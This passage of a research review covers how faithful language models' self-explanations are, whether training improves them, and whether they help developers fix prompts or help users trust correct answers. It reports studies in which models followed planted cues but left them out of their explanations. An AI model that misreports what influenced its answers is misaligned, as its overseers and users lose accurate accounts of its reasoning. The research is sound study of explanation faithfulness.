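More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 choose which factors to name. In the advisor task, the share of answers that omitted a factor with higher sufficiency fell from 76% without reasoning to 40% at the highest setting. The order of the named factors didn't improve as steadily. All these scores also depend on how drastically the researchers changed a factor. In a comparison on two Claude models, the first-named factor's necessity was 0.573 when they replaced a client's details with very different ones, and 0.412 when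 they used similar ones. Pawar and colleagues therefore recommend treating an explanation as a set of claims to test. A developer would test the named factors first, then some that the model didn't name.

### Why an explanation can predict well and omit the cause

Self-explanations look much better in these results than in the planted-cue tests, where several leading models almost never reported a suggestion that had changed their answer. Mayne and colleagues describe a planted-cue test as a special case of their own, with one related input that differs in one respect. They object that planted-cue tests become uninformative as models learn to resist the cues, though recent models still follow simple ones.

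Both sets of results can be true, because a simulatability score is an average over many related inputs, and an explanation can score high by describing the model's usual criteria. Sonnet 4.5's account of the executive's income would have predicted its answers correctly whenever occupation decided them, but it failed when race or marital status decided them. A planted cue is an unusual influence by design, so an account of the usual criteria is likely to omit it.

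The test's result also depends on which related inputs the developer chooses. Suppose the assistant says it refused the kettle refund because it can't discuss payments. The developer writes 20 similar customer messages, and a colleague predicts 14 of the replies correctly without this explanation and 18 with it, so the explanation cuts the colleague's errors by two thirds. But the hand-off rule was in the prompt all 20 times, so the test could not show that this rule is also enough to cause a refusal. Varying the customer's message shows how the assistant treats customers under the present instructions, but the developer has to vary the instructions to find out which one to change.

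Nearly all of Mayne and colleagues' evidence concerns choices between two options, and they regard extending the measure to free text as an open problem. In a smaller test with questions about social stereotypes, explanations closed only 9.4% of the gap for Qwen3-32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B.

### Judging explanations by their usefulness

Some researchers think the field pays too much attention to faithfulness alone. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, a position paper without experiments, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue that self-explanations can be very useful even though they are highly plausible and questionably faithful. They want researchers to judge explanations by actionability, meaning how well an explanation helps people make better-informed decisions and take effective action. On this view, a self-explanation is an argument for a person to evaluate. It can raise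 an assumption or alternative the person had missed, even if it isn't a literal record of the model's reasoning.

They also criticize the usual tests of faithfulness, which change the input and compare the outputs. They point out that outputs vary between runs, that the model can answer from memory, that a trivial edit such as removing a comma can change an answer, and that an unnatural edit may itself cause the model to refuse. Even asking for an explanation can alter the decision it is supposed to explain.

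The tests are still worth running, but they need to be designed with these problems in mind. The shop's developer can measure the effect of a trivial edit, such as rewording the greeting, by seeing how much it changes the refusal rate. An edit to the payments rule counts as evidence only if it changes the rate by more than that. The developer should also either include the request for an explanation in every version of the prompt or make it only after the reply.

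Herrewijnen and colleagues write that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, and they don't propose usefulness as a substitute for faithfulness. Their warning is plainly true for a doctor choosing a treatment, but a developer risks less. If the assistant blames the wrong rule for its refusals, the developer loses a few minutes editing that rule and seeing that the refusals continue. Explanations that suggest the right edit one time in three could still be worth requesting if the developer tests every suggestion before using the new prompt with customers.

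### Training models to give faithful explanations

Prediction and intervention can also supply a training signal, as in CREDIT, which corrects a model's statement of what it relied on. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, instead reward reasoning traces that let an observer predict the model's behavior. The model answers a question with a cue in the prompt, then again without it. An observer model reads the first trace and predicts the second answer. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its trace until the observer gets it right, for up to ten attempts. Training then makes the successful traces more likely and the failed ones less likely. This discourages the model from misreporting whether it followed a cue, but not from following cues.

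For cues, they measure how well the observer can tell from the trace whether the cue had an effect:

score = √(share of influenced answers recognized × share of uninfluenced answers recognized)

If the observer recognizes half of the influenced answers and 98% of the uninfluenced ones, the score is 0.70. A model whose explanations always cited the cue would score zero, because the observer would never recognize an uninfluenced answer.

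Training raised this score by about 35 points on a 100-point scale, in experiments with models of up to 235 billion parameters. It worked better than explaining the test to the model or asking for more reasoning. But when Hase and Potts tried more general pairs of questions, for example by changing "most" to "least" or asking about a different substance, training improved the observer's accuracy by only about two points. This may be because a trace about a cue only has to add whether the cue changed the answer, while the answer to a general question may depend on anything the model has learned about the subject. The improvement also didn't carry over to cues against an answer, because the training had used only cues in favor of one. The shop's rules likewise forbid certain actions, but nobody has tested whether the same limitation applies to them.

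Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, used a simpler reward. They inserted either a single word or an opinion into a question, then gave the model a point if its explanation mentioned an insertion that had changed the answer or left out one that had not. For example, "Jordan stayed late at the office" could become "Jordan secretly stayed late at the office", which might change the model's view of Jordan's motives. An inserted opinion could be a teacher's belief that the answer is A.

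The measure of success was the correlation between whether something influenced the output and whether the model mentioned it, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For inserted words, training raised this correlation from near zero to 0.536 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.404 for Qwen3-8B. The insertions mattered in half of the test cases. If a model also mentioned them half the time, these correlations would mean that it was right about whether they mattered in about 77% and 70% of cases. For opinions, the paper reports 0.664 and 0.607, but it gives the same two numbers for a different experiment, so they may be a copying error.

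In that other experiment, the researchers trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. The models became fairly good at this, with correlations of 0.537 and 0.552 for inserted words. Yet their ordinary explanations still failed to mention the influences they had learned to detect. A developer may therefore get a different result from asking "Did the payments rule change your answer?" than from asking "Why did you refuse?"

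The trained models also wrote shorter explanations, especially when they judged that the insertion had no effect. Cheah and colleagues see this as a way to avoid false mentions, but warn that it may remove context that readers need. They determined which insertions mattered by testing the models before training, so some of the improvement may come from trained models changing their answers to fit those old labels.

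The skill hardly transferred between the two kinds of insertion. Llama trained on single words reached a correlation of 0.178 on opinions, but training it on opinions didn't help with words. Qwen showed no comparable transfer in either direction. So a provider that wants its models to report the influence of a customer's standing instructions would probably have to train them on examples of such instructions.

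## Do explanation tools help developers fix prompts?

A faithful explanation helps the shop's developer only if it leads to a working prompt or shortens the time needed to find one. Most studies of explanation tools instead measure things such as whether people like the tool or can answer questions about the model afterward. A developer can like a tool and learn from it but still ship an assistant that refuses valid refunds.

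### How developers debug prompts

Liang, Yang and colleagues studied developers who, like the shop's, write prompts that run inside software (*Understanding Developer Information Needs for Software with Embedded Natural Language Prompts*, 2025, revised 2026). They interviewed 16 developers, watched 8 change a prompt in their own projects, and surveyed 50, including the 8 they had watched. From the interviews and observations, they compiled 50 questions that developers need to answer when they change a prompt. They compared these questions with the features of 72 tools and found 16 questions that none of the tools addressed.

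The developers debugged prompts mostly by hand. They read the prompt, guessed which part had caused the output, edited it and ran it again. One put screenshots of two versions' outputs side by side and described the process as "a lot of manual comparison and eyeballing". Another kept switching between the old and new outputs in a code editor. In the survey, 81% said they often or always tried fixes in response to unwanted behavior, making this the most frequent of the 25 tasks listed.

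Sometimes the fault was in the code around the prompt, not in the prompt's wording. An agent that played a video game went wrong because this code gave it information about hidden levels. Its developer was the only one who used a tracing tool to see what the model had received. Another developer, building a coding agent, spent over 55 minutes working out how the code assembled the prompt.

Few participants seem to have run the same prompt repeatedly. Liang and colleagues mention only one who did so to look for patterns, although others may have done so for other reasons. Without repeated runs, a developer can easily mistake ordinary variation in the output for an improvement caused by an edit.

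### What developers want to know

The survey asked how often developers need the answer to each question and how helpful it would be if a tool supplied it. The table gives the percentages who answered "often" or "always", and "very" or "extremely" helpful, for the main debugging questions:

| Question | Frequent | Helpful | Tools that address it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which part of the prompt might be the cause? | 88% | 85% | 2 |
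| Which part of a change might have caused the behavior? | 67% | 90% | 0 |
| Which part of a change might explain the difference between two versions? | 83% | 86% | 0 |
| Which part of the example, context or input might be the cause? | 58% | 75% | 0 |
| Which part of the source code might be the cause? | 83% | 70% | 0 |
| What does the model say the reason is? | 29% | 73% | 4 |
| What should I change in the prompt? | 86% | 81% | 28 |

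These percentages overstate the demand, because people rated a question only if they had already called the broader task frequent or worth supporting. Of those who rated the question, 73% wanted help finding out what the model gives as its reason, but only 41% of all respondents wanted support for debugging through a model's explanations. Only 24% said they often debug this way, and 31% said they rarely or never do. The sample may also be unusual, because the 8 developers Liang and colleagues watched were graduate students, and most of the other respondents came from 1,231 invitations that produced 67 completed surveys.

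The last column shows that toolmakers have put much more effort into rewriting prompts than into diagnosing them. A developer with good test cases may not need a diagnosis, since software can try many versions of the prompt and keep the one that scores best. But if no test includes a customer who pastes a card number, the software could delete the payments rule and the prompt could still get a perfect score. None of the 72 tools helped developers judge whether their test cases were representative, although 90% of those who rated this question wanted such help.

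Developers can often use methods they already have to work out which part of a change caused a behavior. Suppose the shop's developer made three edits and refusals became more common. The developer can undo each edit separately and count refusals. This is a leave-one-out test on edits instead of sentences, and it has the same weakness when two edits are redundant.

Another unmet need on the list is directly relevant to that weakness. Of those who rated the question, 92% said they often need to know which other parts of a prompt relate to the part they are working on. If a tool linked the payments rule to the hand-off rule, the developer would have a reason to test them together.

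### Unmet needs and missing tools

Someone may already have tried to meet a need that none of the 72 tools in the sample addressed. The sample doesn't include ContextCite, which scores how much each part of the context contributed to an answer. That is very close to one of the unmet questions in the table. The sample also leaves out Sequence Salience, which was built for debugging prompts.

The way Liang and colleagues chose the tools partly explains this. To find research tools, they searched the ACM Digital Library, a database of computing papers, for titles containing "prompt", kept papers from nine conferences and added tools from an earlier list. The ContextCite paper's title doesn't contain the word. The Sequence Salience paper's title does, but the search would still have excluded the paper if it wasn't from one of the nine conferences.

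They chose commercial and open-source tools differently, including those their participants used, open-source projects with more than 500 GitHub stars, and the tools on OpenAI's and Anthropic's developer platforms, which they checked in October 2026. If ContextCite or Sequence Salience had come into common use, this half of the sample would probably have included it. The unmet needs therefore seem to reflect both gaps in the sample and methods that never reached everyday tools.

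### Whether people like the tools

Several research groups have tested attribution tools on potential users. *PromptExp* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested a tool that masks each token in a prompt and scores how much the output's meaning changes. Ten industry developers had 20 minutes each and rated the results from 1 to 5. In 42 of 50 ratings, they agreed that an explanation was reasonable and accurate. They also saw four sentences whose sentiment a model had misclassified, and in 27 of 40 ratings they agreed that the explanation helped them understand the error. For example, the model had labeled "It is a fun movie, but I do not like it" as positive, and the scores emphasized "fun movie". The study didn't include a task in which participants changed the prompt to correct the error.

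In the third task, participants used the scores to shorten two programming prompts, and in 16 of 20 ratings they agreed that the tool helped. Dong and colleagues don't report whether the shortened prompts still produced correct code. In their example, a participant removed low-scoring phrases, including an instruction not to use augmented assignment (Python shorthand such as x += 1). But a low score can mean that the model ignored an instruction, so the developer may need to strengthen it rather than remove it. One participant suggested that the tool also show the output from each altered prompt, which would have made such mistakes easier to notice.

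Boyle, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *CafGa*, let users choose which pieces of a prompt receive scores. Ten people, six with machine learning experience and four without, used the tool on five kinds of task. They then rated it from 1 to 7:

| Statement | Novices | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| It helps me understand the model | 6.3 | 5.8 |
| It is easy to use | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| I would like to use it frequently | 3.3 | 4.0 |

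Both groups found the tool helpful, but neither was eager to use it often. In the second stage, four experts compared the users' explanations with those from two automatic methods and judged the users' explanations most helpful 64% of the time. One kind of task used prompts with mistakes in their worked examples, much like the dish recommender in the Sequence Salience case study. For those prompts, the experts chose the users' explanations only 50% of the time, as often as those from one of the automatic methods. Boyle and colleagues report only ratings and preferences, not how many of the planted mistakes people found or corrected.

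The largest of these studies is a survey by Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*. Their tool, FeatureSHAP, scores whole requirements or blocks of code instead of tokens. They call the 37 respondents practitioners, but 48.6% were PhD students, 21.6% were master's students and only 18.9% worked in industry. Each person rated six finished examples in which a model had written or summarized code. The median rating was 4 out of 5 for both faithfulness and usefulness.

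For the faithfulness rating, respondents judged whether the most highlighted parts were also the most important ones behind the model's output. They saw one input, one output and the scores, so they could tell only whether the highlighting looked plausible, which isn't faithfulness in the sense used here. Some said the highlighting would help them write a better prompt, but the survey didn't include writing one. One respondent worried about accepting code that handled the highlighted requirements well and ignored the others.

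*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues, which found that data scientists using interpretability tools in their own work trusted the tools too much and drew conclusions that the methods couldn't support. The study predates today's assistants, but a developer could make the same mistake with a heatmap of a prompt, for example by deleting every pale sentence. High ratings from experienced people are therefore weak evidence that a tool will lead them to the right edit.

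### Whether people understand the model

A quiz measures understanding better than a rating does, if researchers compare the scores with something. In *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, Eidt and Feldhus (2026) gave 18 computer science undergraduates about an hour with a tool that combines token scores, attribution graphs and a comparison of the prompt with known kinds of task. A second model explains each chart in words. The students answered three multiple-choice questions about each of the tool's three pages. Novices got 95% right, and the most experienced students got everything right.

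Eidt and Feldhus see the small gap as a sign that the tool made the analyses accessible to people without prior knowledge. But no one took the quiz without the tool or with a different one, so the questions may have been easy. With only 18 students and nearly perfect scores, the study was also unlikely to detect an effect of experience. The students found the heatmap of token scores hardest to use, and it is the page most relevant to debugging a prompt.

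PatchLens, a teaching tool for people without a background in AI, lets users copy part of a model's internal state from a run on one prompt into a run on another and see whether the predicted word changes. Lincroft and colleagues randomly assigned 32 people to PatchLens and 29 to Transformer Explainer, an interactive guide to the structure of language models. Afterward, both groups took the same 13-question test on how models produce text.

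The PatchLens group averaged 7.4 correct answers and the other group 8.7. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.8 fewer correct answers with PatchLens to 0.3 more, so the test doesn't show which tool helped people learn more. Yet the PatchLens group rated its understanding slightly higher, at 3.45 out of 5 compared with 3.30, and reported less mental effort. Only the difference in effort was clearly larger than chance would explain. Within each group, people who rated their understanding higher tended to score higher, but self-ratings were a poor way to compare the tools.

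The groups differed much more clearly in whether people wrote their own prompts. In the PatchLens group, 21 of 32 people wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with 1 of 29 in the other group. This is encouraging for debugging, which depends on trying things out. However, many of these prompts copied question forms from the tutorial, and the test covered general facts about language models, not the cause of a particular bad answer.

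### Finding bugs in agents

Researchers have come closer to testing debugging itself in studies of tools for agents. *AgentStepper* (2026) describes an interactive debugger that shows each change an agent makes to a code base, among other things. Five developers used the debugger to look for a bug in each of two agent programs, and a control group did the same without it. The debugger group identified the bug in 6 of 10 attempts and the control group in 2 of 12. An exact test that treats the attempts as independent gives a p-value of about 0.07, so the result is promising but could be due to chance.

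One of the bugs stopped an agent's code change from taking effect, although the tool call returned a success message. Developers could spot the mismatch because the debugger showed the code before and after the call. A detailed record of the run can reveal this kind of ordinary software fault, so the result provides little evidence about attribution scores or self-explanations. The score also measured whether people identified the bug, not whether they could fix it.

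*DiLLS* (2026) describes a tool that summarizes the behavior of several cooperating agents. Participants in its user study located failures and proposed improvements, but didn't try them, because the sessions were too short. The researchers had no firm list of correct diagnoses to check answers against, so they asked participants to support each answer with evidence.

In the user study of *XAgen* (2025), participants edited prompts while working with a group of agents to improve a badly designed web page or write a section of an academic paper. Some pasted the tool's written rationales directly into their prompts. Participants rated XAgen above a combination of raw logs and a monitoring product on understanding, usability, helpfulness and satisfaction. But 20 minutes wasn't long enough for them to finish improving the agents, and the comparison relies on their ratings, so it doesn't show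 whether the pasted rationales made the agents work better.

No published controlled trial appears to have tested whether developers fix more prompts, or fix them faster, with an explanation tool than by trial and error. One may exist, since the work is spread over several research fields. Without such a trial, the case for these tools rests on how people rate them and on individual examples in which an explanation led to a successful edit.

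### A trial that would settle it

Researchers already run this kind of trial on ordinary code. In *Beyond the Traceback* (2026), 103 people each tried to fix one of four broken Python programs after reading an error message in one of three styles. The researchers recorded whether each person succeeded within three attempts and how long it took. Most people either succeeded on the first attempt or failed all three, which suggests that a trial of prompts should allow more attempts.

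Studies should measure success and time separately. In *I-Rex* (2026), 237 students looked for errors in database queries, some with a debugger. The debugger didn't seem to help them find more errors, but those who used it took about eight minutes less on average. A tool for prompts could likewise save time without increasing the number of repairs. *Show Me Why It's Correct* (2025), a study of tools for repairing programs, rotated bugs and tools among participants and didn't reveal which tool was the researchers' own. This reduces the risk that people favor a tool to please its makers.

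A trial for prompts could use the same safeguards. Researchers would start with broken prompts whose faults they had confirmed by experiment. These should include a single bad instruction, two redundant rules, two rules that cause trouble only together, and a mistake in a worked example, because a tool may help with some faults and hurt with others. For example, leave-one-out scores would quickly expose a single bad instruction but could steer a developer away from redundant rules.

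Every developer in the trial would be able to edit the prompt and rerun it. One group would have nothing more, a second would also see attribution scores, and a third would also see the model's own explanation. A fourth should see a heatmap with the scores shuffled at random, because any heatmap might help by making people reread the prompt carefully. In the dish recommender case, the mistake was on the line after the highlighted one. If shuffled scores helped as much as real ones, the benefit would not come from the scores' accuracy.

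All groups should have the same amount of time and the same number of model calls. ContextCite needs about 32 calls to explain one answer, and a developer without it could use those calls to test edits. The groups should also have the same AI programming assistant, because some developers in the study by Liang and colleagues used one to write new versions of their prompts. An explanation tool might add little if the assistant can try dozens of edits by itself.

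To score the results, the researchers would run each finished prompt several times on messages the developers hadn't seen. With a repaired refund prompt, the model would have to grant valid refunds, decline invalid ones and still respond safely when a customer pastes a card number. The last requirement would catch developers who had simply deleted the payments rule.

The trial would have to be much larger than the existing studies. Researchers would need about 95 independent attempts per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the repair rate from 40% to 60% at the 5% significance level. Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% would take about 385 per group. Each developer could work on several prompts, but attempts by the same person aren't fully independent, so the trial might need more attempts in total.

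## Do explanations help users trust the right answers?

Explanations also affect people who never see the prompt. Suppose the assistant proposes refund decisions, with a reason for each, and an employee at the kitchen shop approves or rejects them. The reasons help if the employee approves more of the right decisions or fewer of the wrong ones. They could also do harm by making the employee approve everything.

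### Why trust ratings are not enough

Many studies ask people how much they trust a system. In *Can AI Help Explain AI* (2026), 128 people read a language model's explanations of charts about an AI model. In their comments, 62.5% described better understanding, more trust or both, while 16.4% described less trust or no change. These comments don't show whether people came to trust the right outputs.

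Microsoft (2024) defines appropriate reliance as accepting correct outputs and rejecting incorrect ones. Measuring it takes two rates:

acceptance of right answers = right answers accepted / all right answers

acceptance of wrong answers = wrong answers accepted / all wrong answers

Suppose the employee reviews 100 right decisions and 100 wrong ones. Without reasons, the employee approves 60 of the right ones and 50 of the wrong ones. With reasons, the numbers rise to 80 and 70. The employee trusts the assistant more, but handles 110 of the 200 cases correctly either way.

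People's reported trust can also differ from their behavior. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) had 26 researchers edit text that a language model had written about scientific papers. One interface gave ordinary citations, and the other matched each claim in the answer to evidence in the papers and marked unsupported claims. Participants reported significantly less trust after using the second interface, but they changed about as much of the text with either one. The amount of editing is a rough measure, since it doesn't show whether participants corrected the wrong passages. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that time pressure and mental effort kept people from acting on their doubts.

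### Explanations that support the answer

In 2021, Bansal and colleagues studied AI systems that gave people recommendations. Explanations made people agree with the AI more often, whether or not it was right, according to the summary in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026).

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested whether explanations help users trust the right answers, using 308 people and a fictional assistant called Theta. They use "explanation" to mean reasons why an answer is correct, which needn't describe how the model produced it. Most chatbots give this kind of explanation without being asked.

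Each person answered eight two-choice questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Theta answered four of them correctly. Each of its answers came with an explanation, links to three sources, both, or neither. Each person saw each of these four formats once with a right answer and once with a wrong one.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
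|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

In the first row, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. The researchers picked questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, so the wrong answers tended to sound plausible.

Explanations raised acceptance of right answers by about nine percentage points and of wrong answers by about seven, averaged over answers with and without sources. Without sources, the increase for wrong answers was only 4.6 points, which could be chance, but the average increase is less likely to be. The explanations therefore mostly made people agree more often and did little to help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

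Explanations also made people less curious. When Theta gave only a wrong answer, people wanted to ask a follow-up question 65.3% of the time, compared with 27.6% when it added an explanation.

### Sources and contradictions

Sources were more useful. When shown without an explanation, they raised acceptance of right answers by about six points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by ten. When shown with an explanation, they lowered acceptance of wrong answers by about six points.

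Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source, and 45 clicked on at least one every time they had the chance. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked on a source gave the right answer 37.0% of the time and accepted the wrong one 63% of the time. Those who had sources but didn't click gave the right answer 24.2% of the time. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reading the source.

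The sources in this experiment were also better than many that people see in practice. Kim and colleagues found that all were real and relevant, and they tended to be accurate. A link to the wrong page could make an answer look more credible without helping anyone check it, and the citation experiments described earlier showed how easily a citation can move to the wrong passage.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking experiment in which 208 people could open the documents behind an AI system's verdict. Those who said they relied more on the AI tended to use its explanations, while those who said they relied less tended to use the documents. The experiment doesn't show whether reading the documents made people rely less on the AI or whether people who already relied on it less chose to read them.

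An explanation can also show that the answer is wrong. Theta wrongly answered "yes" to the question about Brazil, but its explanation put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which means Brazil has roughly half of the continent's people. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves like this. People still accepted 69.7% of those answers, compared with 83.3% of the wrong answers with consistent explanations. The contradictions weren't planned and occurred in only three questions, so some of the gap may come from the questions themselves.

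### Longer explanations and confidence

If explanations persuade people regardless of accuracy, longer ones may persuade them more. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested this with 301 people in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024). Each person read a model's answers to 40 multiple-choice or trivia questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

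A score called AUC measures how well these estimates separated right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' own token probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78. The probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful that the explanations didn't convey.

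In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanation and how sure it sounded. The shortest version was a bare statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]", with a median of nine words. The long versions had medians of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident in those with a bare statement. But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with long explanations (average AUC of 0.54) than with bare statements (0.57).

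The wording also had a strong effect. "I am not sure" lowered people's confidence, which is useful if the model is unsure. To estimate the benefit, the researchers kept only the cases where the wording happened to match the model's token probabilities. In those cases, people estimated the models' accuracy more closely and distinguished right from wrong answers better than they did with the ordinary explanations. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't become more accurate, probably because few of them knew enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one.

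An application needs the token probabilities to choose its wording this way, and several providers withhold them. The experiments used older models, including GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, and newer models may express doubt differently in their ordinary replies.

### Warnings, highlighting and missing answers

Other researchers keep the explanation and try to make people read it more critically. In *To Rely or Not to Rely*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) gave each of 400 people two logic questions from the LSAT (the American law school entrance test) and two photographs of jars whose contents they had to count. People answered each question alone, read GPT-4o's advice, and answered again. The advice on the logic questions was right half the time.

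One group saw the ordinary advice, which included an explanation. For a second group, the researchers added a sentence telling people to verify the information. For a third, they highlighted words that the model had given a low probability. A fourth group saw the reasoning without the final answer and had to work out the answer themselves.

The researchers looked only at cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice, since only then did the person have to choose between them. Their main measure is a ratio:

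appropriate reliance ratio = share of good advice followed / share of bad advice followed

A ratio of 1 means that people followed good and bad advice equally often. The ratio can rise even when people follow much less of the good advice. For example, if they go from following 60% of good advice and 40% of bad advice to following 30% and 15%, the ratio rises from 1.5 to 2.

On the logic questions, only the warning significantly improved the ratio. Highlighting made people better at rejecting bad advice, and so did leaving out the answer, but people also seemed to follow less of the good advice, though that drop wasn't statistically significant. On the jars, none of the changes improved the ratio. Bo and colleagues conclude that such measures mostly reduce reliance on all advice, good or bad.

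The warning's success is encouraging because a warning is easy to add, but the evidence comes from only two questions in one of the two tasks. People may also learn to ignore a sentence that appears under every answer. None of the changes made a significant difference to how many logic questions people finally got right. Across all groups, advice raised accuracy from 36.0% to 46.1%. Accuracy would have reached 62.1% if people had always chosen the right answer when either their own answer or the advice was correct.

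### Reasoning traces and two-sided explanations

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati tested more kinds of explanation, including the reasoning traces that some models display. They gave high school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a demanding Indian engineering entrance exam. Participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem.

Each person judged whether DeepSeek-R1's answers to eight problems were correct, and earned a 25-cent bonus for each correct judgment. Half of the answers were wrong. The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions: the answer alone, or the answer with the full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, a one-sided explanation of why it was right, or a two-sided explanation with arguments for and against it. A second model wrote the one-sided and two-sided explanations after DeepSeek-R1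 had answered. For the one-sided explanations, the researchers instructed it to explain why the answer was correct, even when it wasn't.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
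| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

In Palod and colleagues' study, traces helped people distinguish right answers from wrong ones as well as two-sided explanations did. Traces raised acceptance of right answers by 14.6 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative" and that only two-sided explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Summaries also led people to accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones than the answer alone did, though by smaller amounts than two-sided explanations, which the paper describes as the only condition to do both.

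The paper's measure of "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong, has a similar problem. The paper reports that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust, but the rate was lower in all four groups that saw explanations (40.9% to 43.9%) than in the group that saw only the answer (47.3%).

Most of these differences could be due to chance. Each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgments, so the difference between two rates has a standard error of roughly seven points. The clearest result in the table is the traces' effect on right answers, at about 2.2 standard errors. The one-sided explanations' effect on right answers, 13.6 points, is only just past the usual significance threshold. The most favorable result for two-sided explanations, a 7.3-point drop in wrong answers accepted, is about one standard error. Even the traces' effect is tentative,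 because each person made four judgments, which aren't independent, and the table allows many comparisons.

In an appendix, the researchers compare every condition with the two-sided one, so they don't test traces against the answer alone. Two of their 12 regression comparisons on accuracy and acceptance are significant. Compared with people in the two-sided condition, those who saw only the answer had lower odds of judging it correctly (an odds ratio of 0.72), and those who saw a one-sided explanation had higher odds of accepting a wrong answer (1.73). The appendix also gives the plain differences between the groups, and the uncertainty intervals for both of these results include zero. The regression intervals are narrower than a simple calculation from the same number of judgments would give, although allowing for repeated answers from one person normally widens them. It is therefore safer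 to rely on the plain differences.

Participants said 83.0% of the time that one-sided explanations helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for traces. Yet a different model wrote these explanations after the answer existed, and the people who read them accepted the most wrong answers. When participants found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly, compared with 35.6% accepted and 66.7% judged correctly when they didn't.

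Two-sided explanations may still be worth a larger study. They can help only if the case against a right answer looks weaker than the case against a wrong one. In the example Palod and colleagues print, the answer to a calculus problem is right, and the arguments against it are mostly mistakes someone might make, such as forgetting a factor of one half. A reader who can't do the calculation can't tell whether the model made them. Such arguments could make people doubt right and wrong answers equally.

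### When explanations have helped

Si and colleagues had already tried a similar approach in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2024), where people checked factual claims. One-sided explanations from a model made people rely on it too much when it was wrong. Giving reasons why a claim might be true and why it might be false reduced this overreliance, but didn't make people significantly more accurate than using a search engine did. With only 16 people per condition, the study may have been too small to detect moderate differences.

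In *LLM4Trust*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) report a larger benefit. They asked 20 volunteers to predict how much one member of an online community trusted another, using a network of ratings between members. Each person saw 12 questions twice, once without and once with a model's step-by-step reasoning. The researchers removed the model's final answer so that people would read the reasoning carefully. Accuracy rose by 28.97% and confidence by 24.73%, presumably as percentages of the levels without reasoning.

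This reasoning may have helped because people could check it against the network in front of them, but it could also have helped by revealing the answer. The models were right on about 67% of questions from the same dataset, so a volunteer who just worked out which answer the reasoning supported could have done fairly well. The study doesn't report how often people followed reasoning that led to a wrong answer, so we can't tell whether they checked it carefully or copied its answer. Seeing every question twice may have helped too, depending on the order.

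Bo and colleagues argue that explanations should help people verify a recommendation, and that this doesn't require a fully transparent system. The other experiments mostly fit this view. Participants could check the contradiction about Brazil with simple division, and acceptance fell. Links let people check a fact elsewhere. Most participants couldn't check anything in the explanations of exam problems, so they had to judge by how convincing the text sounded. Among participants who said they knew an answer immediately, those who saw only the model's answer judged it correctly 80.0% of the time, the highest rate of any condition, though these groups were small.

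People may not check an answer even when they can. The researchers who used the claim-by-claim interface were experts and had the evidence on screen, but the interface didn't change how much they edited. The shop could make checking easier by showing its employee the delivery date, the order date and the relevant policy clause next to each proposed refusal. The employee can compare these in seconds, whereas a paragraph on why the refusal is fair takes longer to read and may persuade the employee without helping them check.

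### How often the AI is wrong

Whether an explanation helps also depends on the AI's error rate. If the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, the share of cases that people judge correctly is:

correct judgments = a × (acceptance of right answers) + (1 − a) × (1 − acceptance of wrong answers)

In the exam study, the AI was right half the time (*a* = 0.5), and people judged about 60% of its answers correctly with either traces or two-sided explanations. If acceptance rates stayed the same but the AI were right 90% of the time, people would judge 72% of answers correctly with traces and 66% with two-sided explanations. If the AI were right only 20% of the time, they would judge 52% correctly with traces and 56% with two-sided explanations.

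If the AI were right 90% of the time, people who accepted every answer would score 90%, higher than in any condition of the study. An explanation that only made people agree more often would then improve their scores without teaching them which answers to doubt. People would probably also accept more answers once they noticed that the AI was usually right.

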